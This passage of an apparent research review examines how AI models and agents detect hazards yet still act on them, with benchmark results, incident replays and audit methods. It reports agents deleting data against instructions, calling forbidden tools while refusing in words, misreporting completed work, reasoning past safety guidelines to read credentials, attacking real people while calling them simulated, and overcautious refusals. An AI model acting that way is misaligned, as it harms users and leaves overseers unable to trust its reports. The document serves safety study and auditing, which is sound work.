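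- Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, found that models could extract warning signs from the later part of a nurse's conversation with a patient, yet deleting parts of it barely changed their urgency ratings.

The language study is the most convincing of these, because the severity rating and the recommendation came in the same reply. The study doesn't establish that going to the emergency room was the right advice. In the cancer study, a model could mention the correct step and then reject it for a bad reason, which is closer to a mistaken judgement than a lost signal. The models in the triage study found the warning signs only when asked to look for them.

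*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) describes a case in which a competing rule seems to have determined the model's answer. A patient with ten days of a sedative left, and no doctor willing to prescribe more, asked how to taper off it. In all five answers, Claude Opus warned that stopping suddenly was dangerous but declined to give a schedule. It gave a schedule every time when a psychiatrist asked about such a patient. Across five models, patients were about 13 percentage points less likely than doctors to get the advice that safety training discourages, with no significant difference for other advice.

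It is debatable whether Claude's response to the patient was inadequate. Claude also suggested several ways to get an interim prescription, and according to the benchmark's own reference answer, ten days is too short for a safe taper. In addition, Claude graded its own answers in the main analysis, and an independent grader found almost no difference between Claude's answers to patients and to doctors.

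A model may also leave out a hazard because its implicit threshold is too high. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) offers a way to check this. The researchers asked a model for the probability that a patient needed emergency care, asked separately for a recommendation, and worked out which relative weights on missed emergencies and unnecessary emergency care best explained its choices. If a model gives a 30 per cent chance of an emergency and still advises waiting, its estimate may be fine and its weighting of the two errors may be at fault.

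### Does a successful probe show that the model registered the harm?

When a probe detects harm in a model's activations, the probe may be recognising the harm rather than the model. A harmful answer therefore does not necessarily mean that the model represented the harm and then discarded it. In the triage study, each probe had 3,584 adjustable weights and about 320 training messages, so it could have fitted almost any set of labels. Testing on new messages rules out memorisation, but the probe could still have learned to detect hazards from raw information about words.

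In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks for this problem. They gave each word a random label and trained an identical probe to predict it. If the probe learns the random labels about as well as the real ones, its success is little evidence about the model. Control tasks work for words because the same words recur in the test data, but they work badly for whole requests because no probe can predict a random label for a request it has never seen. A better control for requests is to train the same probe on word counts, or on activations from a system that makes no decisions.

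*CG-Probes* (2026) comes close to that last control. It found medical urgency along a single direction in embeddings (lists of numbers computed from patients' questions), without any model writing advice. If urgency is that easy to read from a question's embedding, finding it inside a model that gives advice is weak evidence about that model's judgement.

Probes can also respond to something that merely accompanies harm, such as the style of one dataset. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested probes that detect false medical statements. The probes lost only about 0.03 in AUROC between specialties and 0.10 between formal and informal language, but the losses between datasets varied. The natural remedy is to compare requests that differ in little except harm. Zhao and colleagues' exceptions partly do this, because they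 break the usual link between harm and refusal.

Li and Harris tested a more closely matched pair of requests. One asked for a tutorial teaching developers to repair login flaws, and the other asked for a tutorial teaching attackers to exploit them. They copied the harmful request's layer-16 activations, at the final token only, into the run on the harmless request. The model then began by saying that it could not provide tutorials, but went on to explain how developers could repair the flaws. A random replacement of the same size did not have this effect. The result rests on one pair, and the copied activations may have carried a refusal signal as well as a harm signal.

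The remaining objection is that the model may not use the information it contains, as with the probes for counting objects and for truth. The evidence that models use information about harm is better than for most properties. Zhao and colleagues found that pushing harmless requests along the harm direction changed the model's stated judgement and made it refuse, so later layers can use this information. But an artificial push may be much stronger than any signal that occurs naturally. If later layers can't pick up the signal at its normal strength, the model has not registered the hazard.

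In the triage study, activations for the hazards that Qwen flagged were distinguishable from those for the hazards it missed, with an AUROC of 0.81. Some of the missed hazards may therefore have been represented only weakly, even though the probe could still separate them from harmless messages.

Failed probes are ambiguous too. *Before the Choice* (2026) reports a preregistered test in which a probe did little better than chance, although the model had shown it could do the task. Either the information was not there or the probe could not read it. Probe results therefore can't establish that a model missed a hazard or that it recognised one and discarded it.

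The inference is reasonable for attacks like DAN, where the harm signal is present in the prompt and the same kind of signal can cause refusals. It is weaker for the reasoning models, because their probe may have detected only the subject of the request. Switching off attention heads restored refusals, but a model that refused everything would pass the same test, so the refusal rate on harmless requests is also needed. The inference is weaker still for the triage probe, at least until someone tests that probe separately on the real messages.

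None of these studies follows one failed request through every step, from a matched comparison to removing the signal and then repairing the later layers. Most of the failures come from deliberate attacks or altered models, so we don't know how often an ordinary model recognises harm in an ordinary request and complies anyway. Researchers need access to activations to find out, and these studies probed only open models with at most 72 billion parameters.

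## Agents that recognise a risk and take it, or fail to pass it on

Discarded signals are easier to study in agents than inside a single network, where finding one requires a probe. Many agents write out their reasoning before each step, then call a tool, then tell the user what they did. Researchers can compare the reasoning, the tool call and the report, and look for a risk that appears in one but has no effect on the next.

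### One risk, three tests

Tang and colleagues tested each model three times on the same dangerous situations, using ToolEmu, an environment in which a language model simulates the tools. In one case, a user asked an agent to delete every item on a to-do list with "Test" in its title. The search returned two tasks in progress (revision for a maths exam and preparation for a presentation), and Claude 3 Opus deleted both without asking.

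In the knowledge test, the models judged whether an action was risky from a short description. In the identification test, they judged this from the full record of the run. In the execution test, they received the record only up to the risky step and carried on as the agent. The last two columns of the table give execution results with remedies.

| Model | Knowledge | Identification | Execution | With safety instructions | With verifier and abstractor |
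|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.7% | 88.4% | 18.3% | 55.2% | 79.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 98.5% | 77.1% | 25.6% | 50.0% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 81.1% | 9.1% | 53.6% | 72.3% |
| GPT-4 | 99.4% | 60.4% | 18.6% | 49.1% | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 82.0% | 8.5% | 26.8% | 71.6% |
| DeepSeek chat model | 99.3% | 63.1% | 11.3% | 42.1% | 64.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4% | 88.4% | 15.6% | 69.2% | 78.1% |
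| Llama 3.1 70B | 98.8% | 78.4% | 4.9% | 16.5% | 45.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.7% | 85.1% | 7.6% | Not tested | Not tested |

These models date from 2023 to early 2025 and are now several generations old. The gap between identification and execution was no smaller in the more capable ones. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, did little better than the rest.

The verifier in the last column is a second copy of the agent's model. It judges each action the agent proposes, and if it objects, the agent receives the criticism and tries again. Another copy, the abstractor, first rewrites the run as a short description, because the models judged descriptions better than full records. The average pass rate across eight models rose from 14 per cent to 45 per cent with safety instructions, and to 69 per cent with the verifier and abstractor. With both, failures fell from 86 to 31 per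 cent, a cut of nearly two thirds. Tang and colleagues report a 55.3 per cent reduction in risky actions, but that figure is the rise in the pass rate in percentage points.

### How much of the gap comes from the test design

Every item in the first two tests is risky, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 100 per cent on both. On identification, Llama 3.1 8B scored 85 per cent and GPT-4 only 60, although GPT-4 was a much stronger model. The difference probably has more to do with how readily each model answers "yes" than with how well it judges risk.

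The knowledge test also gives away part of the answer. A typical description says that the agent "deleted the files without verifying their importance", which points out the mistake. In the identification test, the model has to find the mistake itself in a record of what the agent did. In one record, an agent checks the lights at a junction, learns that east-west traffic has a green light, and then switches the north-south pedestrian crossing to "walk". GPT-4o mini judged this not risky. Some of the drop between the two tests is therefore due to the help the description gave.

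Selection creates a different problem for the execution scores. An evaluator model flagged 524 of 934 agent runs as risky, and Tang and colleagues cut these to 328 by removing duplicates and filtering the rest by hand. All the test situations thus come from runs in which an agent had already done something dangerous. Each test also starts with the opening steps of such a run, which may steer the next agent the same way. The pass rates of 5 to 26 per cent therefore don't show how often agents act safely in ordinary work. Even in the original runs, which used cases written to expose risks, the evaluator flagged nothing in 44 per cent.

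To pass the execution test, a run also needs the top safety score of 3, which means almost no chance of harm. A run with a possible mild risk scores 2 and fails, but the published average scores show that most failures were worse than that. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.27 over all its runs. Its perfect runs, 18.3 per cent of the total, account for 0.55 of that, so its failed runs averaged about 0.9. For the other models with published averages, failed runs averaged between roughly 0.65 and 0.9. A score of 1 means a likely mild harm or a possible severe one.

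Some of the gap between identification and execution remains even so. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed identification on 88.4 per cent of the items and failed execution on 81.7 per cent, so it must have done both on at least 70 per cent of them. For GPT-4, the equivalent minimum is 42 per cent. A tendency to answer yes makes the identification results weaker evidence that the models recognised the risks, but the effect of the safety instructions doesn't depend on those results. The instructions tripled Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pass rate without adding any facts about the case, so the model could have acted more carefully on the information it already had.

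That still does not show that the agents registered the risks and discarded them. The agent doing the task cannot use a "yes" from a separate session unless something connects the two, as the verifier does. The verifier's results are also incomplete because the test set contains no harmless tasks, so a verifier that flagged everything might have scored well too.

### What newer agents do after voicing a risk

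A better test would measure recognition and action in the same run. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) cut existing records off at a dangerous point and had 20 models write their next thought and next action. Three judge models then scored whether the thought treated the risk as a concern and whether the action was safe. Only half of the 1,249 items left the agent a safe way to do what the user asked.

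The table covers the items with no safe way through. The last column is the response rate after detection, calculated from the first and third columns.

| Model | Voiced the risk | Acted unsafely | Did both | Response rate after detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.0% | 26.8% | 10.2% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.6% | 32.1% | 16.6% | 78% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.7% | 33.0% | 12.7% | 83% |
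| GLM-5.1 | 72.8% | 32.2% | 11.1% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.9% | 40.0% | 10.3% | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.1% | 71.2% | 29.1% | 44% |

The five stronger models usually heeded a risk once they had put it into words. Claude Opus 4.6 voiced the risk before about half of its unsafe actions, and the other four did so before a quarter to two fifths of theirs. In most of the remaining failures, the models had missed the hazard. When there was a safe way to do the task, the five models acted unsafely in only 5 to 7 per cent of cases and seldom refused.

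These rates are approximate. In a validation sample, a panel of five judge models matched human labels 79 per cent of the time on whether an action was safe, but only 68 per cent of the time on how far a thought recognised the risk. The three judges used for scoring did about as well overall. A model may also recognise a danger without writing it down.

Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) got a similar result with working software in *OpenSkillRisk*. They collected 263 risky "skills" (packages of instructions and code that agents can download) from public marketplaces and paired each with an innocent task. They ran the tasks in command-line tools such as Claude Code and Codex, with harmless stand-ins for the outside world. Depending on the model and the tool, agents warned of the risk and took it anyway in 2 to 8 per cent of cases, and took it without warning in 13 to 49 per cent. The response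 rate after detection, calculated as before, was between 79 and 97 per cent.

Those figures probably understate how often agents go ahead despite noticing a danger, because Liu and colleagues counted an agent as aware only if it told the user. An agent that noticed the danger, said nothing and went ahead would count as unaware. But some of the agents that warned the user and went ahead gave the warning only after the damage, so they may also have noticed the danger too late.

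Reports of real accidents also suggest that agents miss hazards. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 96 reported incidents offline, each with a control version that lacked only the supposed cause. In one of the incidents, in July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted a live database when the user had forbidden changes. The rebuilt version runs the software's tests on the live database, while the control runs them on a temporary one. Across all the incidents, agents built on five current models repeated the reported mistake in 18 to 33 per cent of runs, and in at most 1 per cent of control runs.

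Of the 72 incidents that caused real harm, 62 involved no attacker. In these, the agent did what the user asked and overlooked an ordinary danger, such as the shared database.

### When a choice settles the action

One experiment seems to contradict the idea of a gap between recognition and action. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct 252 dilemmas in which it could keep an assigned goal only by doing something harmful. The model first chose between harm and refusal by answering with a single letter, then acted by calling either a tool that did the harm or one that declined.

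Jaipersaud and Creager also inserted each letter into the transcript themselves, as if the model had chosen it, and watched what followed. After a harmful choice, the model took the harmful action 98.1 per cent of the time. After a refusal, it did so 3.4 per cent of the time. If w is the probability that the model chooses harm, then

P(harmful action) = 0.034(1 − w) + 0.981w = 0.034 + 0.947w

A model that chose harm in 20 per cent of cases would therefore act harmfully in about 22 per cent. These two constants predicted the model's behaviour across the dilemmas almost as well as a rule that let them vary.

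The two studies differ because they test different steps. Tang and colleagues asked whether an action was risky, and someone can sincerely call an action risky and still take it, as surgeons do. Jaipersaud and Creager asked the model which option it would take, then had it act immediately, with the choice still in view. The model had no facts to find, nothing to remember, and only two tools, so little could go wrong between deciding and acting. The result comes from a single model released in 2024, but if other models behave similarly, most signals must be lost earlier, when an agent weighs a risk against its task or doesn't think of the risk at all.

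Other parts of the study support that reading. The model's preference for harm rose with the importance of the goal and fell with the severity of the harm. The researchers scored importance and severity separately, and adding the scores explained 56 per cent of the variation in dilemmas left out of the fitting. A model can therefore fully register a hazard and still accept it when the assignment is important enough.

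The preference also depended on the answer format. On 94 of the dilemmas, written up as short stories, the model chose the harmful action in 48 per cent of its answers when it described its next step in a sentence and in 74 per cent when it had to issue a tool call, with the same facts in both cases. A safety test based only on a model's descriptions of what it would do could miss much of this harmful behaviour.

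Jaipersaud and Creager then spread the facts over a simulated mailbox that the model had to search. Only 2.8 per cent of runs ended in harm, but in 84 per cent the model never resolved the dilemma. Of the runs in which it did reach a decision, about one in six ended in harm. A more capable agent with the same preferences could cause more harm because it would be better at finding the relevant emails.

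### Refusing in words after making the call

Models sometimes refuse a request in words but carry it out with their tools, which is odd if a stated choice settles what a model does next. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) looked for this in six models, using manipulative requests for things like patients' records and tools that returned invented data. A run counted as a mismatch if the model called a forbidden tool but its final reply refused the request and revealed no personal details.

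Cartagena and Teixeira found 219 mismatches, about 5 per cent of the runs, when the system prompt stressed safety. The rate varied widely between models and prompts. When the prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in words 266 times, but in 211 of those runs (79 per cent) it had already called a forbidden tool. The share for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 7 per cent.

Cartagena and Teixeira describe the refusal and the call as simultaneous, but they scored only the reply that followed the last tool call. A model may have realised what the records were only after opening them, too late to prevent the query but in time to withhold the contents from the user. They argue that exploration is unlikely to explain most of the 219 cases because 167 involved a single forbidden call, but late recognition would also produce one call followed by a refusal. Because the reply came after the call, the result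 also does not conflict with the choice experiment, where the words came before the action.

The models' written reasoning is better evidence that some of them recognised the problem before acting. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified the request as an attempt to get round its safety guidelines and decided not to help with it. It then reasoned that the tools had their own access controls, which could decide whether the user had permission, and tried to read four secret credentials, including a database password. Software blocked the calls in that run, but nothing would have blocked them in two of the study's three set-ups.

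As with Uber's reliance on its operator, leaving a decision to the next layer is reasonable only if that layer exists and works, and the agent had not checked that it did. According to a keyword search, Claude acknowledged a risk in its reasoning and went ahead in 222 of the 254 runs where it made a forbidden call without any blocking software. Nobody had compared the search results with human readings of the runs, so the exact proportion means little.

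The models attempted forbidden calls about as often with blocking software on as with it off, but the software reduced the share of runs in which personal data reached the user by 6 to 31 percentage points.

### Instructions and warnings lost in the scaffold

An agent's model can also lose a warning because the scaffold stops including it in the model's input. Language models can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so many scaffolds replace the older part of a long conversation with a summary. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who led alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an agent built with the OpenClaw software to suggest emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until told. By Yue's account, this had worked on a small test inbox, but the real one was so large that the scaffold summarised the conversation and dropped the instruction to wait. The agent started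 deleting emails, and Yue had to run to the computer to stop it.

Once the instruction was missing from the summary, the model could not recover it, however carefully it reasoned. Scaffolds can't keep everything, though, and a summary need not be harmful. The abstractor in the study by Tang and colleagues also summarises, and it made agents safer because its summaries were written for someone judging risk. A general summary of progress on a task may omit a rule about what the agent must not do. It is safer to keep such rules outside the text that gets summarised, or to build them into the agent's permissions so that it cannot delete anything without approval, even if the instruction has been lost.

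Warnings also get lost between agents. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures in teams of agents into 14 types, a scheme known as MAST. Withholding information from another agent and ignoring another agent's input together made up less than 3 per cent of the failures, while mismatches between an agent's reasoning and its action made up about 13 per cent. Most of the tasks were programming and mathematics problems, so these are rates of lost information in general, and warnings may be lost more or less often.

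In one of Tang and colleagues' examples, an agent received a warning and still acted against it. A user asked it to send a record of cryptocurrency trades to "my accountant", whose address was in a file, but the file listed three accountants. The agent picked the first. The verifier, working without the abstractor, objected that the dates were wrong and the data was sensitive. The agent corrected the dates. The verifier advised caution again, but the agent sent the email. With the abstractor, the summary showed that the file held several addresses and that the agent had not asked the user about anything sensitive. The verifier then objected to the lack of consent, and the agent stopped to ask.

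The first verifier warned that the email could expose private data, but it never said what the agent should do about that. Wang and colleagues found that the wording of a warning matters a great deal. After each tool output, they added a warning that named the hazard and its consequence, for example that running the tests would delete the live database. Harm fell for all five models, to 2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most of the harm remained when the note gave only the fact and not the consequence, or when it repeated the rule the agent was about to break. With a note of the same length that did not mention the hazard, harm stayed between 83 and 98 per cent.

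Such a warning requires someone to know the hazard in advance. Liu and colleagues tried something more general, a safety guide that agents could load like any other skill. When loading the guide was optional, unsafe actions fell by 1 to 4 percentage points, because an agent had to suspect a problem before it would consult the guide. When the scaffold loaded the guide at the start, unsafe actions fell by 11 to 21 points, but agents also became needlessly defensive with 22.5 per cent of a set of harmless skills, compared with 1.9 per cent when the guide was optional. For an agent that mostly handles harmless skills, that extra defensiveness could easily outweigh the benefit.

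### Risks left out of the report to the user

An agent's last hand-off is its report to the person who set the task. In 5 to 28 per cent of Liu and colleagues' cases, the agent avoided the dangerous part of a skill, finished the job and never mentioned the danger. Claude Haiku 4.5 did this most often. Some of these agents may have avoided the danger by luck, but if an agent did notice it, that information never reached the user. The user keeps the skill installed, and the next agent to use it may be less careful.

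Staying silent is an adequate response to the hazard within that one task, but not if the hazard is the skill itself, which will still be there for later tasks. Whether the signal counts as discarded therefore depends on how long the hazard lasts, which the agent often can't know. Mentioning every oddity would give the user too many notes to read, but one line about a package that tries to copy passwords takes only seconds to read.

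Agents can also misreport what happened. Wang and colleagues checked the state of the files and databases to decide whether harm had occurred, partly because Replit's agent had given a false account of its actions. Cartagena and Teixeira mention preliminary signs that some models reported that the task was complete after software had blocked a call. A user who reads such a report has no reason to check whether anything was blocked.

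### Approval prompts

Asking the user before a risky step seems to solve many of these problems. In Wang and colleagues' tests, requiring confirmation eliminated the harm for all five models. But the replications ran offline, so they don't show how a busy person would respond to the same sort of question all day. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its programming tool Claude Code approve about 93 per cent of permission prompts. This means that users approve prompts routinely, but it doesn't prove that they click without reading, because careful users would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless.

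Some users give agents permission in advance. Shang and colleagues took cases where agents had behaved safely and removed any chance to check the action before it took effect. In 45 of 86 cases, the agent switched to an unsafe action. Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched in 2 of 10 cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 7 of 13, though these samples are small.

In one of these cases, a user wanted to send a marketing agency a file of customers' names, email addresses and phone numbers. In one version, the user was available, and eight of the nine models held the file back or checked first. In the other, the user approved sharing "standard marketing contact info" in advance and said they would be unreachable, and all nine models sent the file. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still mentioned privacy law before sending it, so its case counts as a discarded signal. The other models no longer treated the file as a concern, and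 most repeated the user's description of it.

The user, who owned the file, had approved sharing it based on a description, and only the agent was in a position to notice that the file contained more than the description suggested. The models arguably did nothing wrong, since they had the owner's approval. But advance permission works well for routine steps that the user can picture, and badly when the agent learns something that the user didn't know when giving it. In that case the agent should wait, even if the user is away and the work stops.

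Designers could have agents ask for approval less often and explain the risk when they do. Most people learn very little from a prompt that shows a command to run the tests, but they have a reason to refuse if it also explains that the tests will erase live customer records. Wang and colleagues' warnings worked on models in much the same way, but they may not work on someone who has already answered dozens of prompts that afternoon.

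## How to audit a system for discarded signals

To find out whether approval prompts work, someone would have to know which of the approved steps were dangerous and what the users had in front of them when they approved. Testing the agent and the prompt separately would not supply that. An audit for discarded signals instead follows individual hazards through the whole system, in seven steps:

1. Choose a set of real hazards without relying on the system's own detector.
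2. Give each event one identifier, and repeat it in every component's log.
3. At every hand-off, record the score, the verdict and the reason for the verdict.
4. Count how many hazards stopped at each point.
5. Replay the lost cases with one component changed.
6. Insert known test hazards into the running system.
7. Count the false alarms that each proposed repair would add.

### Following a hazard from log to log

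If auditors count only the hazards that the detector flagged, it will appear to miss nothing. For a car, people can label recorded drives afterwards, using later frames to identify distant shapes. For a chatbot, auditors can use complaints, police reports and conversations that experts have reviewed without relying on the detector's flags. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly checked a monitor meant to detect models cheating in AISI's tests. It compared the monitor's results with cheating that people had found by hand to estimate how much the monitor missed, and it published its counts as lower bounds.

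Software engineers call the second step tracing. OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard, gives each request a trace number. Every operation for that request logs the number, its start and end times, and the operation that called it. The standard also has conventions for calls to language models and tools, so developers can follow an agent's run from one component to the next. But engineers mostly use tracing to find slow or broken components. A filter can wrongly let a message through without slowing down or raising an error, so its trace looks normal unless developers have added the filter's score and threshold to it.

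An invented record for one request, for a program that steals passwords, shows what those additions are worth.

| Component | Score | Threshold | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the input | 0.91 | 0.50 | Escalate | Malware |
| Second classifier | 0.42 | 0.60 | Allow | Looks like coursework |
| Output classifier | 0.71 | 0.80 | Allow | Below threshold |
| Human reviewer | None | None | None | Never received it |

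The scores show that two of the three detectors found a good deal of evidence of harm, and that the output classifier fell short of its threshold by only 0.09 without receiving the probe's score of 0.91. The verdicts alone would make this look like a false alarm that the second classifier corrected. The reason for each verdict also matters, because different reasons call for different repairs. For example, retraining the second classifier would be a waste of effort if it had allowed the request because it timed out.

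The fourth step turns many such records into a table. For the cascade of a million items, the table would show 1 hazard missed, about 10 discarded by the second classifier, 59 left in the reviewers' queue and 30 handled. An engineer with only the second classifier's test results would probably start by improving that classifier, although the queue loses about six times as many hazards.

### Replays, test hazards and the cost of a repair

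A replay can show which component made the difference if little else changes. Uber's rerun of the Tempe data changed many things at once, so it couldn't identify which repair mattered. Changing one part at a time can also mislead, because one loss can hide another. If Uber had removed only the one-second delay, the rule against braking to soften a crash would still have applied, and the delay would have looked almost harmless in the replay. Auditors therefore need to test at least some pairs of changes. Five suspect components give 5 single changes and 10 pairs.

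A replay of recorded driving also stops matching the recording as soon as the car acts differently. If the new software brakes two seconds earlier, the car is no longer where its sensors recorded the scene. From then on, a simulator has to supply the sensor data and the behaviour of everyone nearby, so the result depends on the simulator's assumptions.

Chance complicates audits of language models, because the same input can produce a refusal on one run and compliance on the next. Suppose an agent stops at a hazard in 30 per cent of replays, and in 50 per cent after a change to its scaffold. That gap could easily be luck with 20 runs of each version, but with 100 runs of each it would be about three times its standard error.

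*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) used simulated replays to investigate an attack that Claude Mythos 5 attempted during a cybersecurity evaluation. It was a supply-chain attack (tampering with something the victims' software relies on), and it targeted real people who had no part in the exercise. In the replays, the model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that doing so would harm real people. It also often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so.

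That looks like a discarded signal, though, as with the office agents, the question itself may have prompted the recognition. The replays suggest that the model's belief about its situation overrode what it could work out about the harm, so more training on which attacks are harmful would probably not help much. Other companies' models gave similar results.

Auditors can measure the response rate directly by inserting test hazards, because they know the right answer for each one. Airports do this by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans of ordinary bags. A chatbot's operator might insert 50 test conversations. If the filters flag 40 and reviewers respond properly to 24 of those, the response rate after detection is 60 per cent. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 45 to 74 per cent. The reviewers must not know which cases are tests, so someone else has to stop the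 process before anyone contacts the police or a parent.

An auditor also needs to follow the false alarms that a repair adds through to the end of the chain. Suppose the operator of the million-item cascade lowers the second classifier's threshold until it keeps 95 per cent of harmful items instead of 90. On the assumptions used earlier, this recovers 5 of the 10 discarded harmful items and adds about 740 harmless ones. Reviewers still pick 200 items at random, so they now find about 14 harmful items instead of 30, even though the classifier discards half as many.

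### Why a random sample finds so little

Items a filter has rejected are the hardest to audit, because there are so many of them and nearly all are harmless. The second classifier in the cascade discards about 49,500 flagged items, of which about 10 are harmful. A random sample of 1,000 of these contains 0.2 harmful items on average, and about four in five such samples contain none.

An empty sample proves very little. If a share p of the discarded items is harmful, the chance of finding none in 1,000 is

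(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰

which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.003. At 95 per cent confidence, then, an empty sample rules out only a harmful share above 0.3 per cent, and 0.3 per cent of 49,500 is about 150 items. If the classifier had discarded 150 harmful items while keeping 89, it would be catching 37 per cent of those it received, not 90. The auditor's sample would be just as empty in many such cases. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding even one of the 10, reviewers would have to read about 12,800 items, or 64 times as many as they have time for.

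Reading the discarded items with the highest scores works much better. If the scores are normally distributed, as assumed earlier, the top 1,000 contain about 6 of the 10 harmful items. But the auditor learns nothing about items with low scores, which would include any hazard the classifier can't detect. The auditor could instead read the top 500 and a random 500 of the rest. That finds about 4 of the 10, twenty times as many as a purely random sample. But if the random 500 include no harmful items, there could still be up to about 290 among the rest, a weaker guarantee than a purely random sample of 1,000 would give.

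The choice depends on whether the auditor wants examples to learn from or a limit on the total. In both cases, it helps to also rank the items that the second classifier rejected by the score the first classifier gave them. Those the first scored very high are worth reading, whatever the second's score, because the two classifiers disagree about them.

Severity should also affect what reviewers read. Suppose the auditor divides the discarded items into groups and wants the most precise estimate of the total harm they contain. The number to read from each group should then be proportional to

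N × w × √(p(1 − p))

where N is the number of items in the group, w is the harm done by one real case, and p is a rough guess at the share that is harmful. In an invented split, 1,000 of the discarded items concern biological weapons, with w at 100 and p at 0.1 per cent, and 48,500 concern petty fraud, with w at 1 and p at 0.02 per cent. Of 1,000 readings, about 820 should go to the weapons group, which holds only 2 per cent of the items. To estimate totals afterwards, the auditor has to undo the uneven sampling. A harmful item from a group in which reviewers read one in 100 counts as 100.

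*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a very large audit with the same two stages. Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during evaluations that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but the search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and those contained a fourth. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

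The scan found all four known incidents, which served as test hazards, but this is only somewhat reassuring. A process that caught only 47 per cent of incidents would still find all four one time in 20. Anthropic also knew what those four looked like when it designed the scan, so they were probably easier to catch than unfamiliar ones. The first search is a useful warning because its main gap came from the choice of transcripts, which a better search method would not have fixed.

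### Scoring perception by what the planner needs

In a car, auditors can often measure a loss without waiting for an accident, by asking what each perception error does to the plan. Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, treat the planner as choosing the action with the highest expected utility, a number that combines safety, comfort, progress and traffic rules. A perception error then matters only if it changes how the best action compares with some alternative. Let p be the true scene, q the scene as perception describes it, a* the best action for the true scene and a an alternative. The damage is

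Δ(a) = [E_q U(a*) − E_q U(a)] − [E_p U(a*) − E_p U(a)]

where E_q U(a) is the expected utility of action a if the scene is as perception describes it, and E_p U(a) is the same for the true scene. The score, called TIP after the paper's title, is the lowest value of Δ over all the alternatives the planner considered.

In one of the paper's examples, a car 2 metres wide is on a road 6 metres wide with a traffic cone. The cone is 2 to 3 metres left of the car's centre line, so the car can drive on without hitting it. Driving on safely has a utility of 0, braking hard has −5 and hitting the cone has −10, so driving on is better than braking by 5. If perception places the cone 0 to 1 metre left of the centre line, driving on appears to cause a collision and is worse than braking by 5. The error therefore scores −10. If perception had instead placed the cone 2 to 3 metres to the right, it would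 have been off by 5 metres rather than 2, but the error would have scored zero because the car could still have driven past the cone.

Li and Yang object to an older measure, the planning KL-divergence (PKL), which scores an error by how far it shifts the car's planned behaviour. Like the planning score that Ceccarelli and Montecchi used, PKL doesn't distinguish a harmless detour from a path into an obstacle. An error can also greatly weaken the planner's preference for a plan without changing the plan. In another test, ten drivers judged which of two perception errors was worse in 258 pairs of scenarios. Where the measures disagreed, the drivers sided with TIP over PKL 61 per cent of the time, and with TIP over a standard detection score 82 per cent of the time. The 61 per cent majority is fairly modest, and drivers' impressions are only a rough guide to harm.

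An auditor who wants to know where a lost signal caused harm should look first at the last moment when a response would still have worked. Li and Yang simulated a missed detection by deleting a stationary vehicle ahead of a car that was travelling at 14 m/s and needed about 30 metres to stop. PKL and a distance-weighted detection score rated the error as worse the closer the vehicle was. TIP rated it worst at 30 metres, because at 20 or 25 metres the car would have hit the vehicle even if it had detected it. In Tempe, the last moment for an effective response was about 2.2 seconds before impact, when the software's label and forecast were both wrong.

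TIP can find losses at the hand-off from perception to planning, but it doesn't evaluate the planner's values. If perception describes the scene perfectly, q equals p and the score is zero, whatever the planner does next. Waymo's planner could have driven into the utility pole with a perfect TIP score if the pole's low damage score had been part of the planner's utility function. Li and Yang also warn that scores from different planners are not comparable, so a team that changes its planner has to measure its perception again.

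### Monitors that check the plan or the road

Some of the same checks can run while the car is driving. In *System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles*, Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues (2024) present SPARQ, a neural network that predicts whether a plan is still safe when perception has missed something. They trained it on recorded drives in Las Vegas. In a typical training example, they deleted a vehicle from the scene, had a planner make a plan without it, and then graded the plan with the vehicle restored. SPARQ learned to predict the grade from the incomplete scene, the plan and the missing vehicle's position. If it rates a plan as unsafe, it can suggest a safer one.

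The table gives results for the most dangerous class of plans. The other methods assume that the overlooked vehicle could make any physically possible move.

| Method | Dangerous plans caught | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| SPARQ | 92% | 72% |
| Reachable area, changing speed | 99% | 30% |
| Reachable area, constant speed | 92% | 35% |
| Both vehicles steer towards a collision | 94% | 23% |

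SPARQ doesn't solve the problem of missed hazards by itself, because it needs a separate monitor to locate the overlooked vehicle. Chakraborty and colleagues were surprised to find that it also worked when perception had overlooked nothing, catching 96 per cent of the plans that would still have led to safety violations. In those cases the planner had the information but produced an unsafe plan, so SPARQ also caught discarded signals.

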